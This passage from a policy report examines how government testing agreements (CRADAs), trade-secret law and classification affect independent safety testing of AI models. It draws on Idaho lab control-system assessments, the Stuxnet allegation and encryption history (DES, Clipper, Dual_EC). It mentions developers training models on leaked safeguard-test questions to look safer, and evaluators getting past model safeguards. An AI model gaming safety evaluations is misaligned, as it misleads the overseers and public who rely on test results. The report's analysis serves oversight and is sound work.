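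The laboratory had tested both products before, and it used the 2011 tests to check whether Siemens had fixed the weaknesses found earlier. In the first product, Siemens had fixed several important ones, but others remained and the team found many new ones. In the second, Siemens had fixed most of the earlier weaknesses. These results are the most direct evidence that the program improved products, because the laboratory checked the repairs itself.

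Siemens then had six months to send the Energy Department an after-action report. The company had to list what it had done about each weakness, the fixes it had distributed and any alerts it had sent to customers. The department also asked what Siemens planned to do about any weakness it had not addressed.

The public waited much longer than Siemens for the results. The laboratory completed its report on the first product in August 2011, within about two months of the end of testing. It dated the combined final report October 9, 2013, and deferred its release for five years, as the CRADA statute allows, until October 9, 2018. Because the five years ran from the final report, the release date fell more than seven years after the first tests. By then, the findings were probably of little use to a utility choosing a system or protecting one it already had.

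The laboratory produced other reports on named products. *ABB SCADA/EMS System* (Davidson, Permann and colleagues, 2004) gave a baseline account of a system from the manufacturer ABB. The entry for the laboratory's Siemens report in the Energy Department's public catalogue also refers to assessments of products from Itron and Rosemount. These reports describe individual products, but there are too few of them to support a comparison across the market.

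### The Stuxnet allegation

An earlier test of a Siemens product led to an allegation that the US government had used a defensive program to prepare the Stuxnet attack. Stuxnet was a computer worm that targeted Siemens controllers and damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Its creators launched it in 2009, and security researchers discovered it in 2010.

On January 16, 2011, the New York Times reported that US and Israeli intelligence services had developed the Stuxnet worm together, according to *Israel tested Stuxnet on Iran, with US help* (2011). Infosecurity Magazine's summary of the story, *NY Times: Stuxnet was a US-Israeli effort to disrupt Iran's nuclear program*, said that development began in 2008, when Siemens worked with Idaho National Laboratory to identify weaknesses in Siemens controllers. It said the Department of Homeland Security then briefed US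 officials on the findings. The implication was that Israel had used this briefing, with US help, to develop the worm.

The joint test was never secret. Marty Edwards of the laboratory and Todd Stauffer of Siemens described it to Siemens customers at a 2008 conference, in *Control System Security Assessments* (Edwards and Stauffer, 2008). Their schedule called for Siemens to ship the system from Germany to Idaho Falls in May, testing to run from July 1 to September 15, and Siemens to receive the final report on November 15. The test was part of Homeland Security's program, not the Test Bed, and covered a different product from the two that Idaho tested in 2011.

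Siemens had explained its reasons at the same conference, two years before the worm was discovered. It wanted to improve the product's security, learn from the laboratory's experts and help customers comply with new government rules. It also noted that no official body yet certified the security of control systems. The security company F-Secure later said that Siemens apparently believed the testing was meant to protect industrial systems.

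Edwards, who by 2011 led Homeland Security's control-system response team at the laboratory, told the Los Angeles Times that no research done there "was leveraged to create Stuxnet". Edwards added that the laboratory had only identified design flaws that the industry had known about for years. In KAZU's *Stuxnet Raises 'Blowback' Risk In Cyberwar* (2011), Edwards repeated the denial but would not comment on what other government agencies might have done.

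Siemens and the laboratory tested the product together, and Stuxnet attacked Siemens equipment. The evidence that the US and Israel built the worm became stronger in 2012, when the Times reporter David Sanger published an account based on interviews with US officials. The officials spoke on condition of anonymity (Bekker, 2012). But none of this shows that the worm's creators used Idaho's findings.

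Edwards' denial does not settle the question either. A former intelligence official told KAZU that such a weapon would probably be developed so secretly that people at Homeland Security would not know about it. Edwards could have been sincere and still not have known where a copy of the findings went. If the industry already knew about the flaws, the worm's creators may not have needed the laboratory's help, but they could still have had it.

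Even an unproven allegation like this can make companies less willing to cooperate. Industry officials had told GAO in 2007 that they hesitated to report security incidents, partly because they did not know how the government would use the information. Siemens kept cooperating, however, and its next tests at Idaho began less than three months after the Times story.

Idaho's published descriptions of its agreements cover public disclosure but not use by intelligence agencies. An AI developer has more reason than a control system company to worry about such use, because the developer hands over the model itself. An attacker can learn where to look from a report on a control system, but a capable model with its safeguards off could do part of the attacker's work. A testing agreement could limit the use of the model and the results to evaluation and require a record of who receives them. The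 developer would still have to trust the government to comply.

### Better products, but few answers for buyers

The program's main strength was the access vendors gave researchers to complete systems and expert support. The 900 hours allowed serious work on selected targets but not an examination of a whole product, since the largest systems had millions of lines of code.

Vendors helped choose the targets, so they could have steered the laboratory away from their weakest areas. The process made this harder in the Siemens assessments, because the list included targets that would interest an attacker as well as those the company had requested, and the team could add more as it learned about the system. The number and severity of the findings suggest that Siemens did not keep the researchers away from serious problems.

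Published accounts do not show whether a vendor could change the laboratory's conclusions before it received the final report. Siemens' report is blunt about the repairs the company had not made, so it shows little sign of softening. Vendors did have a great deal of power over how the findings were used afterward. When the researchers presented specific findings at meetings of a vendor's customers, they used only those the vendor had approved.

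Outsiders could rarely check a finding, but some customers found a way to learn more. Twelve utilities in the United States and Australia formed a consortium with ABB to pay for another assessment at Idaho, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *ABB and Energy Utilities Form Consortium to Fund SCADA/EMS Cyber Security Assessment*. One aim was to make sure that ABB had fixed all the weaknesses found earlier. The consortium's chairman, a manager at one of the utilities, said that sharing the cost made the research affordable. This worked because the customers knew one another, met regularly and could put pressure on the vendor together.

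Adverse findings were made public, but mostly as combined results. Homeland Security was responsible for warning infrastructure owners about weaknesses but was slow to do so. According to GAO, the department's emergency response team issued only nine notices about control systems between 2003 and June 2007. Companies were reluctant to report problems, and the department had no quick way to share sensitive information with the private sector. It set up a standard process for this in 2010, after GAO recommended one.

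Even the number of assessments is unclear. In the same 2008 interview with Iversen, Kenchington referred to 15 control systems assessed, 13 completed assessments and 11 completed assessments. The figures may count different things, such as laboratory tests and site visits.

The evidence that vendors improved their products is stronger. By 2008, six vendors had developed more secure versions of their systems, and 82 utilities had downloaded a fix that one vendor had based on the laboratory's advice. These figures come from Kenchington, who had an interest in the program's success, but outside experts also told GAO that the laboratories' tests had made individual products more secure. Some vendors might have made the same repairs without the program, but Idaho found many weaknesses that vendors did not know about and could hardly have fixed otherwise.

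### Where AI models differ from control systems

A weakness in a control system is usually in a specific part of the software or its settings. The vendor can repair it, and the laboratory can repeat the attack to see whether it still works. A dangerous ability in an AI model is harder to separate from the model's legitimate uses, so the developer usually leaves it in place and adds safeguards against misuse. Retesting then means estimating how often people can get past the safeguards, and a small change in the wording of a request may change the result.

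The best argument for Idaho's secrecy was that control systems stay in service for years and each utility must install its own fixes. A developer that runs an AI model on its own computers can update it for every user at once, so the need to keep a repaired weakness secret may end within days or weeks. A delay as long as the one in the Siemens case would be very hard to justify. The argument for secrecy is stronger when the developer has released the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because the developer cannot stop people from running the old version.

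Private disclosure to customers would also protect fewer people from AI risks than from weaknesses in control systems. A utility that learns about a weakness in its control system can monitor its network more closely or block outside connections. Most people whom an AI-assisted attack could harm are not the AI developer's customers, and they couldn't protect themselves in similar ways even if they read the report. Governments, hospitals and companies that screen orders for dangerous materials could use some of the findings, but a developer may have no contract with them and no commercial reason to tell them.

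Two or three months of testing was reasonable for a control system that a vendor would sell for years, but an AI developer may release another model soon after an assessment that long, and the evaluators would have to begin again. They could start work before the model is finished, or keep a standard set of tests ready and spend most of their time on what has changed.

Pooled reporting could still work for AI, although it would hide companies' identities less well. Idaho had many products to combine, while the Commerce Department's AI testing center has announced agreements with only five developers, so readers might guess which company a finding concerned. But the center could report results as fractions, as Fink and colleagues did. For example, it could say that it had tested whether ten models would help with chemical weapons and had got past the safeguards of four. This would tell the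 public much more than the total number of evaluations, and the center would not have to name a developer or describe a method.

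## How ownership and trade secret terms limit what can be tested and shown

Idaho's vendors could control who saw the findings about their products because their agreements gave them rights over confidential information. CRADA partners get similar rights from 15 U.S.C. 3710a, the federal statute that authorizes CRADAs. The statute's secrecy rules can prevent a laboratory from reporting a danger, which its rules on who may use the partners' inventions seldom do. In a test of an AI model, the secrecy rules could cover most of what an outsider would need to check the finding.

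### Who owns an invention

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, a company that keeps title to an invention by its own employees normally gives the government a free, permanent license to use it for research and other government purposes. If a laboratory employee contributed to the invention, the laboratory can license it to the company or transfer ownership, and must at least offer an exclusive license within a field of use negotiated in advance. The government again keeps a free license, which it can use worldwide and through contractors.

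Suppose a laboratory and an AI developer jointly invent a filter that catches requests for help with nuclear weapons. The developer could take an exclusive license for commercial chatbots, and its competitors would then need its permission to use the filter. The government could force the developer to license the filter to a competitor only in exceptional circumstances, such as a health or safety need that the developer was not reasonably meeting, and the developer could challenge the decision in court. The government has no such power over an invention that the developer's employees made alone.

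Anthropic has already developed a similar tool, a nuclear risk classifier, with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. Anthropic mentioned it when announcing a wider partnership with the department, but did not say who owns the classifier or whether other developers can use it. A safety tool does the most good when every developer has it, so an exclusive license would be bad for the public even if it were normal for a CRADA.

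Competitors sometimes have reasons to refuse a license. Mowery's *Using Cooperative Research and Development Agreements as S&T Indicators* describes a $250 million CRADA in which Intel, Motorola and AMD worked with three national laboratories on a new way to make computer chips. The partners needed patents owned by other organizations, including Lucent, a competitor that was developing an alternative technology. An AI developer that owned a good method for testing models could be equally reluctant to share it with rivals or critics. The AI consortium's template avoids this problem by putting joint inventions in the public domain.

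But most findings about a model are not inventions. Nobody can patent the fact that a model gave a correct answer about a toxic chemical, so the laboratory's freedom to report it depends on the secrecy rules.

### Company secrets and joint results

The statute treats information that the company brings to the project differently from information that the project produces.

| | Company secrets | Joint results |
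|---|---|---|
| What the rule covers | Trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the laboratory obtains from the company | Research results that would count as such secrets if a company had supplied them |
| Is secrecy mandatory? | Yes | No, the laboratory's director or the agency may choose it |
| Time limit | None | Five years, or up to 30 in some cases |

Both rules affect requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for a federal agency's records. The act allows an agency to withhold trade secrets and confidential business information it gets from outside the government, but the CRADA statute forbids the agency from disclosing a CRADA partner's secrets. If a developer working under a CRADA gives evaluators technical notes on how it trained a model, the agency must refuse to release them for as long as they remain confidential.

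Joint results needed a separate rule because a government scientist's own measurements do not come from a company, so the usual exemption from the Freedom of Information Act might not apply. Under this rule, officials may exempt joint results from the act for up to five years if the information would have been a protected secret had the company supplied it. Results withheld this way are known as protected CRADA information.

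After the five years, a requester can ask for the document again, but the agency must still remove any company secrets. A report on an AI model could therefore become public with its conclusions included but its description of the model blacked out. The five-year embargo on Idaho's Siemens report shows that agencies use embargoes for findings about security weaknesses as well as for new products.

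Congress added the 30-year option in 2021 for information, "including nuclear technology", that might need longer protection to reach the market. The option is a poor fit for safety findings because nobody intends to sell them. A set of questions about weapons might still be dangerous to publish after five years, but the agency would need some other legal reason to withhold it, because the danger is unrelated to commercialization.

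Since protection for joint results is optional, an agency can agree in advance to leave some of them unprotected. It could promise, for example, to treat any conclusion about whether a model helps with chemical weapons as public unless another law requires secrecy. Without such a promise, the parties could disagree about whether the conclusion qualifies for protection. The developer might argue that a bad result is commercial information because it would drive customers away. The agency might reply that the rule protects knowledge a company uses to compete, not embarrassing facts about its product. The statute does not settle this, and the parties will find it easier to agree before they know the result.

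### Why companies joined and left

Reviews of the Energy Department's CRADAs only partly support the usual argument for generous terms, which is that companies would otherwise stay away. GAO's *Technology Transfer* (2002) surveyed the 12 laboratories that did almost all of the department's work with industry. Between fiscal years 1996 and 2001, the laboratories' active CRADAs fell from 1,111 to 606, while their fully paid "work for others" agreements rose from 604 to 1,527.

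The paid agreements attracted clients partly because the client usually kept title to any inventions, while a CRADA partner had to negotiate over them. Many businesses chose to pay the full cost, even though the laboratory's scientists usually did not work closely with them on these projects.

The loss of federal funding explains more of the decline in CRADAs. Congress had set aside money for partnerships, including as much as $214 million a year for the nuclear weapons laboratories and production plants, but phased out most of that funding in the late 1990s. Laboratories then told many partners to pay the full cost or lose the project. At Oak Ridge, active CRADAs dropped from 256 to 79 in one year. By fiscal year 2001, partners were providing 76 percent of the support for CRADAs, in money or in kind.

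GAO also asked laboratory managers to rank eight barriers to working with industry. The list did not include weak trade secret protection or the division of patent rights. The closest item was a requirement that products from the joint work be made substantially in the United States or that the partner show some other benefit to the US economy. Managers at seven of the 12 laboratories considered this an important barrier, and some said it caused trouble for multinationals such as IBM and Procter & Gamble. Nine objected to the rule that partners pay in advance.

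These rankings suggest that an agency that wants more cooperation should look at costs and delays before it offers more secrecy. They do not show that companies are indifferent to secrecy. Every CRADA partner already had strong legal protection, so the managers could not observe how many companies would have left without it.

GAO reported in 1994 that four contractor-run laboratories took an average of about 7.5 months to put a simple CRADA in place. By 2002, Los Alamos needed about three months after funding approval. But in GAO's *Technology Transfer* (2009), officials at all 17 national laboratories said that mandatory terms could cause difficulties for partners, sometimes slowing negotiations or driving companies away.

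Some laboratories had found ways to reach agreements faster. Brookhaven used standard agreements that the department had already approved, and could sometimes complete one in a day. Sandia and Los Alamos signed "umbrella" CRADAs with large companies such as Goodyear and Chevron. These set out who would own the results and each side's rights to review the other's draft publications, and left the scope of each project for later.

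In AI testing, an umbrella agreement would also let the government and the developer agree on draft review before the model existed, when neither knew whether the findings would be favorable. A developer that negotiates review rights after hearing about a serious problem has much more reason to demand a veto.

Academic case studies also found that ownership was only part of the problem. *Improving the Effectiveness of Public-Private Research-and-Development Collaboration* (Ham and Mowery, 1998) examined CRADAs at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory. According to Mowery, they studied five projects, with budgets from less than $1 million to more than $20 million, and interviewed staff on both sides. Most of the laboratory's teams could not start work before final approval. In some cases the researchers agreed informally on a project's goals, then did nothing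 for months, and the goals often changed considerably in the meantime.

Ham and Mowery concluded that improving CRADAs would take more than new rules on intellectual property. They also recommended more flexible budgets and continuous contact between the research teams, among other changes. The five projects date from the program's early years, and the department later changed some of its policies. But delays like these would do more damage to an AI assessment because developers replace their models so often.

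Their study also found that CRADAs worked best when they drew on a laboratory's historic missions. This is encouraging for tests of nuclear risk at the weapons laboratories, whose scientists have expertise that AI developers could not easily hire.

### How the Genesis Mission divides rights to AI materials

The CRADA statute's ownership rules concern inventions, but an AI test also produces prompts, model outputs and modified weights, which may be valuable or dangerous without being patentable. The Energy Department deals with these directly in some recent terms for one funding program of the Genesis Mission, its initiative to use AI in scientific research. The version for Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, is in its *Clause H.46* (2026).

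The clause is for funded research projects, not safety tests, but it uses the CRADA statute to protect the projects' results. Participants must sign a "Bridge Agreement" that covers rights in "AI Artifacts", which include datasets, code, model weights, prompts, outputs and test suites. For projects with proprietary data, the agreement must allocate the rights in any artifacts the project generates, so the parties have to decide, for example, who owns the record of a model's answers.

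Two differing definitions leave some doubt about what counts as an AI artifact. One includes anything "created, used, or improved" under the Bridge Agreement, which could cover a model that a company lent to the project. The other covers only artifacts that the participants develop during the work. A developer that lends an unreleased model to a laboratory would want the contract to expressly exclude that model from the definition.

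Projects can be open or proprietary. In an open project, the government gets unlimited rights in all data it receives, and the department encourages participants to publish. In a proprietary project, a company can restrict data it developed earlier at its own expense, and can protect "Curated Data and Model Data" from the project for up to five years unless the department authorizes a different period. The clause does not define those two terms, so a testing agreement that copied them would need to specify whether "model data" includes evidence that a model is dangerous.

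The government can remove confidentiality markings that the clause does not authorize, after giving the company at least 30 days to correct them. A similar term would be useful in AI testing because developers have an incentive to mark everything confidential, and an evaluator who cannot remove markings may have to negotiate over every page.

For two years after a project ends, the proprietary terms also require a participant to get the department's approval before giving non-public data to foreign-controlled organizations, including those in allied countries. If an AI testing agreement used the same wording, a developer would need permission to show its American test data to the UK AI Security Institute.

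### Model weights and versions without safeguards

A developer keeps ownership of a model it submits for testing. If the weights are secret, the CRADA statute forbids the government to disclose them, with no time limit. This is reasonable because anyone with a copy could run the model without paying and try to remove its safeguards.

Legal terms alone cannot prevent theft, however. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* warned that unreleased weights and training data are valuable targets for spies, and that every new institution with access gives attackers another way in. CSIS also noted that OpenAI had reported breaches aimed at details of its model designs. A testing agreement should therefore limit who can hold or use a copy of the weights, and probably require the laboratory to keep them on a few well-guarded computers.

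Ownership becomes less clear if the evaluators change the model. A developer that removes the safeguards before a test is still supplying its own property. But if a laboratory trains the model further to stop it refusing requests, the new weights combine the developer's work with the laboratory's. The statute's invention rules do little to settle who owns those weights, because weights are not an invention in the ordinary sense.

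The simplest solution is for the developer to own the modified version of the model and the laboratory to delete its copy after the test. That reduces the risk of theft but prevents the laboratory from repeating the test if someone questions the result. The developer could instead keep a sealed copy for an agreed period and let the evaluators, or a second team, test it again. Neither arrangement requires the laboratory to withhold its findings about what the model did.

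### Keeping test questions from the developer

In an ordinary CRADA, the government protects a company's secrets from the public, but when it tests an AI model, it also needs to keep its test questions from the company. A developer that has the questions can train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and that model's score will then be a poor measure of how it handles new questions.

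Training a model on the questions from a knowledge test makes it look more capable than it is. A developer can also train a model to refuse the particular questions in a safeguard test, which makes it look safer than it is. A misleadingly good safeguard result is the greater worry, because the developer benefits from it and the public may rely on it.

The statute's secrecy rules restrict disclosure by the government but do not stop the partner from using joint results in its own work. The contract has to limit that use, for example by forbidding the developer to store the evaluators' prompts, show them to the staff who train its models, or use them as training data.

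A developer's promise to protect the evaluators' questions is hard to check when the model runs on the developer's computers, because the evaluators have to send their questions there. Running the model on government computers would avoid this, but the developer would have to hand over the weights. A third party could also run the test if both sides trust it. Running the model at a government site is probably worth the extra security work for a small set of highly sensitive questions. For routine tests, a ban on storing prompts and a regular supply of new questions may be enough.

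DualChem, the chemistry test from Scale AI's CRADA with the government, shows how evaluators can keep questions secret and still publish results. According to *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026), experts from CAISI and elsewhere in the government helped define the test's scope and question categories. Chemists, most with advanced degrees, wrote the questions on subjects such as molecular design, synthesis and purification.

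In the published results, participants with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32 percent on dual-use tasks without a language model and about 48 percent with one. This comparison is more useful for judging risk than a model's score alone because it measures what the model adds. It does not show that the participants could have made a weapon, which would also require materials, equipment and practical skill.

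Scale also asked models to rate how harmful a request could be and found that their ratings agreed only weakly with the experts'. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the models or the experts were wrong, because only a few people have seen the questions. Independent chemists could inspect a sample of the questions under a confidentiality agreement and report whether the experts' ratings were reasonable. Scale could also publish questions it no longer uses, if they are safe to release.

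Neither Sehwag nor FedScoop identified the owner of the DualChem questions. If they are Scale's trade secrets, the government may never be able to publish them without the company's consent. If they are joint results, the government can ordinarily withhold them as protected CRADA information for at most five years. Scale may prefer to keep control of the questions because it hopes to build more such tests. An agency that pays for or helps develop a test should at least secure the right to use it with any developer and to let another evaluator check it.

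A safety test built from published papers may include material that models have already seen, even if nobody leaks the questions. OpenAI could not rule out this problem in MedChemBench, a benchmark it released in November 2026 that tests whether models can help with drug discovery, not whether they are dangerous. The benchmark's 99 questions draw on 117 papers and patents, according to IT之家's *OpenAI推出MedChemBench基准，评估AI辅助药物研发能力* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site.

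Secret questions also lose value as models improve. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks in dual-use biology tests were no longer informative, and that recent gains were mostly on the difficult ones. An agreement that protects one set of questions for years is less useful than one that pays for replacements. Evaluators also need to keep some older questions to compare new models with earlier ones.

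### Transcripts of the model's answers

A transcript of the evaluator's prompts and the model's replies is often the best evidence for a finding, because another expert can read it and judge whether the model gave real help or merely sounded confident. But transcripts are hard to release. The prompts may reveal secret test questions, the replies may contain dangerous instructions, and the developer may object that the model's written reasoning reveals how the model works.

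The legal protection for a transcript could depend on where the model runs. If it runs on the developer's servers, the developer can argue that the government obtained the transcript from a company and must never disclose it. If the laboratory runs the model, the transcript looks more like a joint result, which the agency may withhold for five years or release at once. Such different protection for identical words would make little sense, so the parties should agree in the contract, before testing, how to treat transcripts.

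The developer can protect its secrets without owning every transcript. The evaluators could own the transcripts, let the developer identify specific trade secrets, and remove only those passages before showing the rest to an outside reviewer. The evaluators should keep a complete copy because someone may later question whether the deletions changed the meaning.

The Genesis terms already let the government give a company's restricted data to Energy Department laboratories and nonprofit research institutions for evaluation, as long as the recipients do not use it for anything else or pass it on. A similar term in an AI testing agreement would let a second team check a finding without making the transcripts public.

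### The written finding

The most convincing argument for strong protection is that evaluators need it to get access. No developer would hand over an unreleased model if a competitor could obtain it through a public records request, and evaluators could then test only the released version. A government that can't compel access has to offer terms that companies will accept.

Readers of a safety finding need the test conditions and the numbers of attempts and successes, but not the model's weights, the training methods or the full set of questions. A laboratory can usually report the conditions and counts without revealing how the developer built the model. It may have to describe a successful attack only in general terms until the developer has fixed the problem.

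A developer may still want to keep those facts private, because a bad result can drive away customers or lead a regulator to act. The CRADA reviews give no reason to think companies would refuse to take part without this extra protection, but they do not rule it out. Most companies in those reviews wanted help with a product. A developer that volunteers for a safety test gets less in return and takes a greater risk with its reputation, so it may well be quicker to leave.

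Secrecy about the findings makes it hard for outsiders to judge a joint test. Suppose a developer announces that government scientists tested its new model for chemical risks and found no serious problem. If the transcripts and the number of attempts are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether the scientists spent two months on the test or two days. If the material counts as the developer's trade secret, the developer can publish the favorable parts whenever it likes, while the government must stay silent about the rest.

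Under the Genesis terms, if a participant releases protected data without requiring confidentiality, the government can remove the protection from that data. An AI testing agreement could extend this principle by requiring a developer that publicly cites a government test to let the evaluators publish the test conditions and their main conclusion. Developers could still keep their models' inner workings secret, but they could no longer use a test to reassure the public while withholding the evidence needed to judge it. The evaluators would also need their own right to publish, because this rule would not help when a developer says nothing about a bad result.

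## How classification changes what outsiders can check

In a joint test, trade secret rules protect the company's information and classification protects the government's, such as its knowledge of how nuclear weapons work. A company can release its own secrets, but only the government can declassify information, so a developer might be unable to publish everything about a test even if it wanted to. Readers then have to rely on people who have seen the evidence but are not allowed to describe it. The history of encryption offers some of the best evidence on how far to trust such people, because the government gave assurances about secret work and outsiders later found out whether they were true.

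### Who may know what

The executive order on classification that President Obama signed in 2009 lets officials classify information that the government owns, produces or controls if they can identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. The three levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. People can see classified information only if they have a clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation, and need to know that particular information for their work.

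The Freedom of Information Act doesn't override any of this. The D.C. Circuit (2025) restated that an agency can withhold information that meets the order's criteria and that officials have properly classified. The order forbids officials to classify information to hide mistakes or prevent embarrassment, so an agency can't lawfully classify a bad test result just to spare a developer embarrassment, although outsiders would struggle to prove that it had.

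The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 sets a stricter rule for Restricted Data, which covers information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons and about producing the materials for them. This information is secret from the moment it exists, whoever created it, without any decision by an official. An AI model that worked out a detail of weapon design from published physics could therefore produce Restricted Data on its developer's own servers. A developer that tested for this ability without the government's help might create documents it had no right to share, even with another evaluator.

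Only people with clearances can judge some nuclear risks. If a model explains how to overcome a difficult step in building a weapon, a physicist without a clearance may find the answer plausible, but only someone who knows how real weapons work can be sure it is correct. That person can't tell the developer which parts the model got right, because confirming a correct guess would give away the secret. Even a score could reveal something to a reader who had the model's answers.

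Evaluators need less secret knowledge in other fields. An independent security researcher can usually find out whether a program designed to break into a computer works, though the government may want to hide which software flaws it knows about and which attacks it can detect. In biology, scientists have published much of the relevant knowledge, so many specialists without clearances can judge whether a model's advice is sound. A secrecy rule that suits nuclear evaluations could therefore hide far too much if agencies applied it to every test of a frontier model.

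### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, asked for a cipher that could protect unclassified government data and commercial data. IBM submitted a design based on an earlier cipher called Lucifer. The bureau had little expertise in cryptography, so it asked the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, to evaluate the design. The bureau published the resulting cipher as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, in January 1977.

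Anyone could read the Data Encryption Standard algorithm, build it and attack it. But IBM and the NSA kept their reasons for the design secret, and two of its features made outsiders suspicious.

The DES key, the secret number that locks and unlocks a message, was only 56 bits long, while some versions of Lucifer had used 128-bit keys. A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values. In 1977, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University estimated that a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, would cost about $20 million, which an intelligence agency could afford but few companies could. The machine could try every key in about 20 hours and would find the right one in about ten hours on average.

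The other feature was a set of eight tables, called S-boxes, that scramble the data by replacing each group of six bits with four bits. Most of the cipher's strength depends on these tables. Hellman and several colleagues found patterns in them that they couldn't explain, and critics worried that the NSA had hidden a shortcut in them for its own use.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence investigated and published an unclassified summary of its findings in April 1978. The committee found that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient and had indirectly helped to develop the S-boxes. It also found that the agency had not tampered with the design and that IBM had made the important decisions. Critics could not check these findings because the full report was classified and the design criteria were still secret.

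More than a decade later, outsiders got evidence they could check. Around 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a new method of attack, differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then studies how the difference changes as it passes through the cipher. The method was very effective against some other ciphers of the time, but against DES it needed about 140 trillion chosen messages, too many to be practical. Biham and Shamir also found that even small changes to the S-boxes could make DES much weaker.

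Don Coppersmith, a member of IBM's design team, explained why in a 1994 article in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development*. The team had known about the attack by 1974 and had chosen the S-boxes to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the design criteria secret because they would have revealed the attack, which worked against many ciphers and gave the United States an advantage over other countries. Coppersmith published the criteria in the article, so other cryptographers could test them against the tables.

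According to an internal history that the NSA later declassified, the agency helped IBM strengthen the S-boxes but also tried to get IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two sides compromised on 56. The S-box changes protected the cipher against a sophisticated attack, but the shorter key made it easier to break by trying every possible key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days.

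Diffie and Hellman had identified the cipher's most serious weakness two decades earlier, without access to secrets, because the key length was public. The critics were wrong about the S-boxes, where they could see the tables but not the reasons for them. If an agency publishes a test and keeps only its reasoning secret, outsiders can still find many of the test's flaws.

The secrecy also harmed people who had nothing to do with DES. IBM and the NSA knew about differential cryptanalysis but kept quiet, so designers of other ciphers went on producing systems that were vulnerable to it. A government evaluator that finds a way around the safeguards of many AI models would face a similar choice. Keeping the method secret would hide it from attackers, but developers who weren't told about it would still have the same weakness.

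### Skipjack and the reviewers with clearances

The government kept even more of its next cipher secret. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls. The government would hold a copy of each chip's key in case investigators obtained permission to listen. The NSA designed the chip's cipher, Skipjack, and classified the whole algorithm. To reassure the public, the administration offered outside experts access to the details and let them publish their conclusions.

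The five reviewers were Ernest Brickell of Sandia National Laboratories, Dorothy Denning of Georgetown University, Stephen Kent of the technology company BBN, David Maher of AT&T and Walter Tuchman, who had led IBM's work on DES. They published an interim report in July 1993, just over three months after the announcement. They found no significant risk that anyone would break Skipjack through a shortcut, or by trying every key within the next 30 to 40 years.

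The second of these estimates was simple arithmetic that anyone could repeat. Skipjack's key had 80 bits, 24 more than DES's, and each extra bit doubles the work. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, it takes 36 years to make up for 24 doublings. For the finding about shortcuts, however, the public had to trust the reviewers, who ran some tests of their own but had little time and relied heavily on the NSA's account of its earlier evaluations.

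The interim report covered only the algorithm. It acknowledged that the security of a call also depended on the rest of the system, and promised to address this in a final report, which does not appear to have been published.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the part they had left for later. Each device sent a block of data that identified the chip and let investigators recover the key. The receiving device checked this block with a 16-bit checksum, a short number meant to reveal errors or tampering. A 16-bit number has only 65,536 values, so a user could try random blocks until the other device accepted one. This took about 42 minutes on average on the prototype card Blaze tested. The user could then communicate with Skipjack's full protection, and investigators could not recover the key from the fake block.

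Blaze could test the chip without knowing how Skipjack worked, because he needed only a prototype and permission to experiment. The five reviewers had asked whether an eavesdropper could break the cipher. Blaze asked whether a user could defeat the access that the chip was designed to give the government.

The government declassified Skipjack in June 1998, after it had largely given up on Clipper. Biham, Shamir and Alex Biryukov soon found an attack that was faster than trying every key, but it worked only on a version with 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds of scrambling and did not extend to the full cipher. The reviewers' main conclusion held up, but by a much thinner margin than readers of their report would probably have guessed.

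Reviewers with clearances could make the same kind of mistake with an AI benchmark. They might confirm that its secret questions are difficult and correctly graded without asking whether the developer supplied the right version of the model or whether anyone acted on the score. Even if their conclusion was right, the public could find it more reassuring than it should.

### How Dual_EC cost NIST its reputation

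After DES, people had a reason to accept the NSA's unexplained advice, but Dual_EC, a random number generator that NIST standardized in 2006, gave them a reason to doubt it. Encryption software needs unpredictable numbers to make keys, because anyone who can predict them can read the messages.

The random number generator Dual_EC used two fixed points on a mathematical curve. The standard supplied the points but didn't explain where they came from. In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that whoever chose the points could know a secret number linking them. With that number and about 32 bytes of the generator's output, an eavesdropper could predict all later output. They could show that a back door was possible, but not that anyone had the number.

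In September 2013, the New York Times reported that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, including the one that specified the Dual_EC random number generator. The report drew on documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. Within days, NIST advised against using Dual_EC, which it later removed from the standard. Cryptographers now also had to question NIST's other work with the NSA.

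NIST asked its outside advisory committee to review how it developed cryptographic standards. The committee recruited seven experts, including the cryptographer Ron Rivest and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, and published its report with their individual comments in July 2014. The committee concluded that NIST could take advice from the NSA but had to be able to assess that advice and reject it when necessary, which meant hiring more cryptographers of its own.

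The review dealt with NIST's procedures and did not establish whether the NSA held the secret number. It could still help, because people could read its recommendations and see whether NIST followed them. The committee's advice also applies to the government's AI testing center, which NIST housed when the center began testing frontier models, because a civilian agency can add little more than its name to an intelligence agency's finding about a model if it can't judge that finding itself.

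The NSA had a conflict of interest that security clearances could not remove. It was responsible for both protecting American communications and reading foreign ones, so a weakness in a standard could help it with the second task. It has a similar conflict with AI models, because a model that is good at finding software flaws would help it break into foreign computers.

### A nuclear test with synthetic prompts

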